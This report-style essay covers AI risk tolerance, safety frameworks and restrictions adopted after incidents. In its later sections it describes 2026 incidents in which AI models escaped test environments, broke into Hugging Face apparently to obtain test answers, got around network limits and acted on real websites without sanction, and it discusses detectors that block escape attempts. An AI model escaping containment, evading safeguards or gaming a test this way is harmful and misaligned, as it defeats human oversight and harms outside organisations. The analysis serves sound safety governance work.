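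Even with the numbers, a company would have to choose which harms to include, how to weigh them against benefits, how much to spend on safeguards and how to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make these choices. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds on their own.

Even Anthropic's detailed risk assessments state many of their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In its section on misalignment (whether models might pursue harmful goals of their own), Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" can mean 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely" 50% to 70%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the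 company fails to contain it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 5%. Two directors could therefore approve the report while accepting risks that differ almost 17-fold.

### Borrowing limits from aviation and nuclear power

If AI companies find it hard to choose a number, they might borrow one of the limits mentioned earlier. American aviation rules limit the probability of the worst failures to one in a billion per flight-hour. Under British nuclear limits, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

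When the risk falls between the two nuclear figures, the operator must reduce it until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). In British safety law, this means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would far exceed its safety benefit. An operator therefore can't stop at 1 in 20,000 just because that is below the upper limit.

ALARP suits AI better than a single number in one respect, because a developer can apply it without a precise risk estimate. The developer only has to show that it looked for further safeguards and that the ones it rejected were disproportionately expensive. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Under ALARP, the company would have to say how much that overhead reduces risk and why it did or did not go further. But under ALARP alone, a terrible risk can be acceptable if nobody knows how to reduce it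 cheaply. The nuclear industry avoids this by also setting an upper limit.

Borrowing the numbers themselves is more dangerous, because each is a rate for a particular unit. At one in a billion per flight-hour, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have such a failure about once every 20 years on average. It isn't clear what the AI equivalent of a flight-hour would be. A limit per conversation would allow far more harm than the same limit per model or per year.

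A more serious problem is that the nuclear figures measure the risk to one person, so they can make a likely disaster look acceptable. Suppose an AI disaster would kill 10,000 people, spread evenly over a world population of 8 billion. If it happened, each person's chance of dying would be about 1 in 800,000. Even if the disaster had an 80% chance of happening every year, each person's annual risk would be 1 in a million, which is broadly acceptable by the British standard, though nobody would accept such a high chance of disaster. The nuclear regulator has separate targets for accidents that kill many people, and an AI company that copied only the best-known figure would leave them out.

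Aviation and nuclear engineers can also test parts, study earlier accidents and specify how a machine will be used. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier AI system can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools and software they connect it to, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A company may therefore be able to state an aviation-style limit but have no way to show that its system meets that limit.

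### Does accepting a risk mean approving of it?

Taking a limit from an existing industry also assumes that the public is content with the risks it already bears. Chauncey Starr defended a version of this assumption in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared death rates from activities such as flying, driving and hunting with estimates of their benefits, assuming that society had reached an acceptable balance by trial and error. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from ones imposed on them, and that acceptable risk grows roughly with the cube of the benefit.

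In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how much risk would be acceptable. The participants thought that most of the current risks were too high, and saw little relation between those risks and the benefits. The risks they would have found acceptable did rise with the benefits, so they shared some of Starr's principles but didn't believe that society followed them.

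The study exposes the weak point in Starr's approach. People may live with a risk because they don't know about it, have no alternative or can't change it. But one survey of 76 people from a civic group can't show what the public wants, and we have seen how easily the form of a question changes the answer.

The same caution applies to inferring a company's tolerance from its conduct. A developer that releases a model has accepted the risk in the sense that it went ahead, but it may have underestimated the risk or believed that a less careful rival would release something similar anyway. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable but that companies need to slow down. He writes that the risks can never be zero but that good choices "can make them very small". Anthropic's releases alone would not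 show how small he thinks the risks should be.

### When competitors become the baseline

*Marginal risk is* the risk that one company's model adds to what other models already cause. Anthropic gives a serious argument for considering it. If one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, the cautious one would lose its chance to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Withholding a model might indeed prevent very little harm if its dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere.

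Total risk can still grow unnoticed when the baseline moves. Suppose each new model may add up to 20% to the existing risk. If ten releases each added the full 20%, the total would be more than six times the starting level (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2), even though every company had kept to its rule. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

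A fixed baseline prevents this drift, and OpenAI and Anthropic each use one in part of their frameworks. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A model that meets either threshold therefore still meets it when rival models become more dangerous.

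OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. If all companies followed that last condition, none could drop below another's safeguards, and the race to lower them would stop. But the condition offers little protection when the other developer has hardly any safeguards, since OpenAI could meet it with slightly better ones.

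Anthropic relies more on disclosure. If it thinks the total risk from AI systems like its own is high and goes ahead partly because its contribution is small, it has to explain the comparison and describe what it did to warn the public. When the argument about its small contribution plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the risk report. The company also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is limited.

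That promise separates the estimate of how much harm a developer's own model would add from the judgment of how much that harm matters. A rival's reckless release may lower the estimate, but it is no reason to think the harm matters less. A developer could ask its directors how much risk its own model may add and how much total risk from all AI systems they would tolerate, and record the answers separately. If the total risk already exceeds what they would tolerate, the directors might still approve a release, but they could no longer call the situation acceptable.

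### How the frameworks score, and what Europe requires

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in older industries. They first posted the results in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

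Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 developers below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. They wanted the maximum acceptable risk expressed as a probability and severity, but found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Many frameworks also did not make clear who had the final say or could veto a release. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven developers scored 0% on internal audit.

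The scores measure what companies have written, so they may miss good practice that nobody documented. Stelling and colleagues also assessed whether commitments were present, not their quality, so a company that announced a precise but reckless limit could outscore a cautious one that wrote "very low". The benchmark came from an earlier framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the assessment. These limitations do little to weaken the criticism of the developers on tolerance, because readers can check the companies' wording directly.

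The law may even encourage developers to keep their thresholds vague. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and it is much easier to prove that a company exceeded a stated probability than that it failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers for more explanation. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to describe and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each major risk, they normally define measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. They must allow a safety margin for errors in their assessments and safeguards, and may go ahead only if they judge each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

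The Code does not say how much risk is acceptable. It requires companies to define the tiers by capability and lets them add risk estimates, so a company can comply without naming a probability. OpenAI, which signed the Code, published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit European and Californian law. OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework, including its 2025 thresholds, as the foundation.

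### A yardstick for the whole industry

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would apply to all developers and would rise as confidence in safety grew. A developer that reached a limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. The same day, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In his essay, Amodei called for a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

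OpenAI suggested *perplexity* as one way to measure progress, alongside other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity is attractive because it takes little compute to calculate and developers can compare it over time, provided they use the same text and count words in the same way.

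But perplexity doesn't capture everything that makes a model capable. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, can make it much better at finding security flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore lead companies to do more of this training instead of slowing down.

Perplexity is also a less direct indicator of harm than the abilities in the companies' existing frameworks. It resembles the computing power used in training, which Koessler and colleagues recommend only as a first filter to decide which models need closer study. Perplexity could still help as a first filter, because a rough measure that rivals agree on may slow a race more than a good one that each company defines for itself.

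A perplexity limit, like any other threshold, would need a reason for its level. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not decided the threshold or what a developer must do to pass. Someone will have to decide how often a monitor may miss dangerous behavior, and the public could learn more about the industry's tolerance from that figure than from the perplexity score.

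## Judging and reviewing restrictions adopted after an incident

During a series of incidents in 2026, AI developers and their customers had to decide how much risk to accept. Some of the restrictions they adopted may have been overdue, and others excessive. A reviewer can't tell which from the dates alone, so they have to look at what each organization had learned, what it restricted and what would end the restriction.

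### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards because they were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026). The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test (Fortune, 2026).

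OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from the company's own disclosures. An internal team noticed unauthorized internet access on May 26. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but staff advised that the test could continue. After another alarm on July 5, OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests on July 7. The break-in began three days later.

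Similar disclosures followed between July 30 and September 18, when Anthropic, Meta and Google each said their models had hacked outside organizations during tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

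### What the organizations restricted

Before the Hugging Face incident, US banks were already blocking outside AI agents from making transactions in customers' accounts. Afterward, several banks also tightened controls on their own agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Unnamed sources told Reuters that banks were separating agents from critical systems, keeping passwords and records out of their reach, and limiting how long the agents could work.

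In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and was holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. On September 3, it released Astra with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly strengthened.

On September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the wider pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. On September 28,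 OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

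| Organization | Restriction | Reason given | Public tolerance | Public end date or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several US banks | Less access and shorter working periods for their own agents | Incidents at technology firms | None apparent | None apparent |
| OpenAI | No training, evaluation or tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around network restrictions | No number | After OpenAI confirms the fix and tests the system further |
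| OpenAI | Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' safety concerns | "An extremely high bar" | None apparent |
| Anthropic | No live web access in internal evaluations | Claude's actions on real websites | None apparent | None apparent |

OpenAI's September pause has the clearest condition for ending, but the company promised only "additional red-teaming", which could take a day or a month. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. No organization appears to have published the highest chance of harm it would accept, so outsiders can't tell whether an organization's risk estimate rose, its tolerance fell, or both.

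### Were these responses proportionate?

The case for the banks' controls is fairly strong. By November, several developers had reported models that went beyond their instructions, so the evidence no longer depended on one story. Banks also knew about weaknesses of their own. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey of 230 US bankers from the first half of 2026. Asked where their bank was least prepared, 34% chose shutting down AI models and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline's 72% is the sum of these two figures, but a bank that is least prepared for something doesn't necessarily lack it. Most of the new controls are also ordinary security measures, such as keeping the bank's passwords from an agent that doesn't need them to answer questions about mortgages.

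On the other hand, OpenAI's models had reduced safeguards and were told to hack something, neither of which is normally true of a bank's agent. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, security researcher Hamiel's *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026) urged a panicking cybersecurity industry to put things in perspective. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* made the opposite complaint, that few people would acknowledge what the incident implied.

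One of Reuters' sources also said the incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. Delaying adoption is harder to justify than limiting access, since a bank can adopt a new model and still keep it away from critical systems. Some delay could be reasonable because more capable models may be better at evading controls, but a bank should be able to show that it delayed for that reason.

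The incident can't explain all of the caution, because much of it came earlier. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported in June that regulators were already pressing banks about data access and controls. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a survey from earlier in the year in which only 12% of 500 large companies were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

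OpenAI based its September pause on evidence from its own systems. Its argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, which turned out to be false. It was reasonable to stop all the work that depended on that assumption, even though the agent had only reached a chatbot. One could object that OpenAI stopped too much, since a single training run had exposed the gap and nobody had found that the agents took nonpublic information from the government sites.

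Others thought OpenAI had done too little. A critique in OODA Loop's *What Happened* argued that the company still didn't understand the problem, despite delaying Astra in August. The September gap gives this some support. OpenAI had said in August that it designed its new controls so that no single compromise would give access to the internet, though it was still moving work into the safer environments then.

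Anthropic and OpenAI also reached different conclusions over the summer. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, a lower estimate of the risk or a higher tolerance for it. Without a stated tolerance from either company, their different actions don't show which was more cautious.

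Anthropic had good reason to keep its tests off the live web, although its October restriction looks severe for incidents with minimal impact. The people who run the affected websites had not agreed to take part in the tests, and some of them worked for government agencies. But tests on a stored copy of the web may miss the behavior that Anthropic had just discovered. The restriction also does not cover internal use, where some of the incidents occurred.

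### Five questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask five questions about any restriction that follows an incident:

- Did the risk estimate change, and on what evidence?
- Did the stated tolerance change, and why?
- Does the rule address the mechanism of the failure or only its surface?
- Does the organization treat equal but unreported risks the same way?
- What does the restriction cost?

Several banks set up teams to examine their systems after the July incident. A reviewer should ask what those teams found, since a bank that discovered that its own agents could reach the payment system has a much better reason for new controls than one that only read about OpenAI. The reviewer can include the finding in the formula for updating incident rates, along with the agents' trouble-free use.

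Developers' figures are hard to apply to a bank. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%) of AISI's tests. In a separate investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found four cases of unauthorized access to outside systems, or about one in 120 million.

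Neither figure is a good estimate for a bank. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had little opportunity to break into anything. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Those transcripts are a better comparison, but the search missed some transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident. A bank needs to count the tasks in which its own agent could have reached something forbidden.

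A change in tolerance needs its own reason, such as a new demand from a regulator. Shock at an incident is not enough. In August, OpenAI announced that it would now require stronger evidence of aligned behavior, which could reflect a higher estimate of the risk or a lower tolerance for it.

A reviewer needs to know what went wrong to judge whether a rule addresses the cause, and people disagree about what went wrong in July. Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" because they think it was a management failure. OpenAI's staff had seen warnings and let the tests continue. The table shows how the right restriction depends on the cause.

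| Main cause | Restriction that addresses it | Restriction that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Models exceed their instructions | Narrower tasks and checks on each risky action | A ban on one developer's models |
| The test environment isn't isolated | Separate systems that testers regularly attack | A written instruction to stay inside |
| Staff override alarms | A rule that work stops until an independent person clears it | More alarms |

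All three causes may have contributed in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a measure that covers more than one of them. When a detector spots a model aggressively probing a test environment or trying to escape it, the detector blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This works even when nobody knows why the model tried to escape, but only if the detector recognizes the attempt.

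News coverage is a poor guide to whether different developers' models carry equal risk. Google's model hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. A bank that banned OpenAI's models in July and kept using Google's would have been responding more to disclosure than to risk. The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents also took place in tests run by the same outside firm, so a bank that reacted to each developer separately could have overlooked what they had in common.

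If customers abandon whichever developer reports a problem, such unequal treatment also gives developers a reason to report less. A bank could instead ask all its suppliers the same questions about past incidents and treat a refusal to answer as a risk. It should also look beyond its suppliers. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that unvetted AI agents were accessing US bank accounts, which limits on a bank's own agents would not prevent.

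One drawback of a restriction is the useful work it stops, some of which may reduce risk. OpenAI said its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays". It prioritized moving safety and alignment research into the new environments, which suggests the restrictions had interrupted some of that work too.

### What happened to laws passed after disasters

Governments have long restricted technologies and industries after disasters, and some of these laws turned out well. In 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. That law helped an official named Frances Kelsey keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market in the early 1960s. The 1937 disaster had shown that companies could sell untested drugs, and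 Congress fixed that general weakness instead of just banning the solvent.

The evidence on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, is more mixed. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, argued that Congress had rushed through several important rules that existing research gave little reason to support. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies and found that the law's costs had fallen over time and companies' financial reports seemed to have improved. The law had survived almost intact, even though the research could not show whether it had caused the improvement or was worth its cost.

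A restriction can also do more harm than the disaster that prompted it. Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and replaced their output with imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that people used less heating as a result, and that the additional deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. This comparison leaves out any later accidents the shutdown may have prevented, so it doesn't prove the decision was wrong. But it shows why a reviewer should count the harm from a restriction as well as the harm it prevents.

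We can't tell from these few famous cases what share of laws passed after disasters are excessive. The cases do suggest that such laws tend to stay in force whether or not they work. Companies that held extra cash after hurricanes stopped doing so within two years, but a law remains until a legislature changes it. *Regulating in the Dark* (Romano, 2012) recommends that laws passed in a financial crisis include an expiry date and a compulsory review. Organizations can include both in their own rules about AI.

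### A rule for reviewing restrictions

The rule has four parts: an immediate temporary restriction, an expiry date, a new estimate of the risk, and a separate decision on tolerance. Organizations should agree on the rule before an incident, including who may impose the restriction and who may renew it.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices, as in the earlier example, but accepts a yearly chance of up to 3% that it will lose $10 million. The estimated chance is 2%, so the agent works without a spending cap. After another firm's agent loses $10 million to forged invoices, the company could adopt this rule:

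> From today, an employee approves every large payment. This restriction ends in 30 days unless the board renews it in writing. Within 20 days, the assessors will test our agent with similar forgeries and update their estimate. Our limit remains 3%, and the board will decide separately whether to change it.

The restriction could be a cap instead of a ban. The agent saves $500,000 a year without a cap and $200,000 with one, and the cap reduces the chance of a loss to a quarter. The table compares the two restrictions over one month.

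| Restriction for one month | Savings lost | Expected loss avoided if the yearly chance is still 2% | Expected loss avoided if it has risen to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | $42,000 | $17,000 | $50,000 |
| Spending cap | $25,000 | $13,000 | $38,000 |

The cap does better than the ban in both cases. It loses a net $12,000 if the danger is unchanged and saves a net $13,000 if the danger has tripled. A possible $12,000 loss is a reasonable price for time to find out which is true. A permanent ban is a much bigger mistake if the chance is still 2%, since it costs the company a net $300,000 a year.

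If the agent rejects the forgeries and the new estimate stays at 2%, the cap ends. If the estimate rises to 6%, the cap would lower the chance to 1.5%, so the company can keep it as a regular restriction and record the new figures with it. If the board wants a limit below 3%, it treats the new answer as provisional, as described earlier.

Over the summer, Anthropic reassigned teams as part of its response to unauthorized actions by Claude. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Criteria for ending a restriction are most useful when they specify how much evidence is enough.

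If a system fails a clear pass-or-fail test in a share *p* of runs, the chance that it passes *n* independent runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate that remains plausible after *n* clean runs. If Claude Mythos 5 passed another 43 runs of AISI's test without an unsanctioned action, that would be strong evidence that its failure rate had fallen below 21%, but the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 clean runs. Even then, the result would apply only to tasks similar to those in the test.

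### Objections to expiry dates

Some people worry that expiry dates invite complacency, because staff may just wait for a restriction to end. OpenAI's decisions in July support this worry: the company resumed its tests two days after the second alarm, with only partial fixes in place, and the break-in followed within days. An expiry date alone would not have prevented that. For severe harms, the restriction should continue past its expiry date if the fresh estimate isn't ready, and someone senior should have to explain the delay. For ordinary errors, the restriction can lapse automatically, so that a company doesn't keep a rule just because nobody reviewed it.

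The opposite problem may be more common. Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two. Congress may have had good reasons, but the example shows that an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a restriction or emergency power will end. To make a review more than a formality, the company can require whoever renews a restriction to cite evidence newer than the incident.

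A stronger objection is that irreversible harms justify lasting caution, because a company can lift an unnecessary ban later but can't undo a catastrophe. Evidence about rare harms also accumulates slowly. By the earlier calculation, ruling out a yearly chance above 1% would take about 300 years of use without such a harm, so a 30-day review can't show that a catastrophe is rare enough.

The objection is valid for the length of the restriction, but a review is still needed. Within 30 days, assessors can find out whether their system has the weakness that caused the incident and whether the restriction covers that weakness. If the board wants a permanent safety margin, it should write the margin into its tolerance for the harm, which applies to every system that could cause that harm, unlike a ban on the one system in the news. The board can review the margin once a year, mainly to check whether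 the restriction itself is causing serious harm, as the shutdown in Japan may have done.

Regulators and the public also expect a visible response. Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue wrote that the attack "deserves an unprecedented response" and asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. *Tech companies play whack-a-mole with rogue AI* (Capelouto, 2026) said in October that governments around the world were hardening their positions. A company that appears to do nothing may lose customers or invite stricter rules, and it should consider those consequences in its decision.

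A temporary restriction can meet this expectation well, since a company can announce it the same day. Publishing the reason, the expiry date and the test for lifting it gives regulators something to check. If a regulator requires a permanent restriction, the company has to comply, but it should record the requirement as the reason so nobody later mistakes the restriction for the board's own tolerance.

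Organizations risk choosing measures that are easy to announce. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argued that official reports after disasters often serve to show that someone has acted, and that little real learning follows. The same could happen with the "AI Kill Switch" bill, which American lawmakers were promoting in August (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). According to Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI could have stopped its tests in June but chose not to. It confirmed its models' involvement on July 20 but did not shut them down until July 23, and on July 29 it found that one was still running. A kill switch would have helped only if OpenAI had also known which models were running and had required someone to stop them when the alarms went off.
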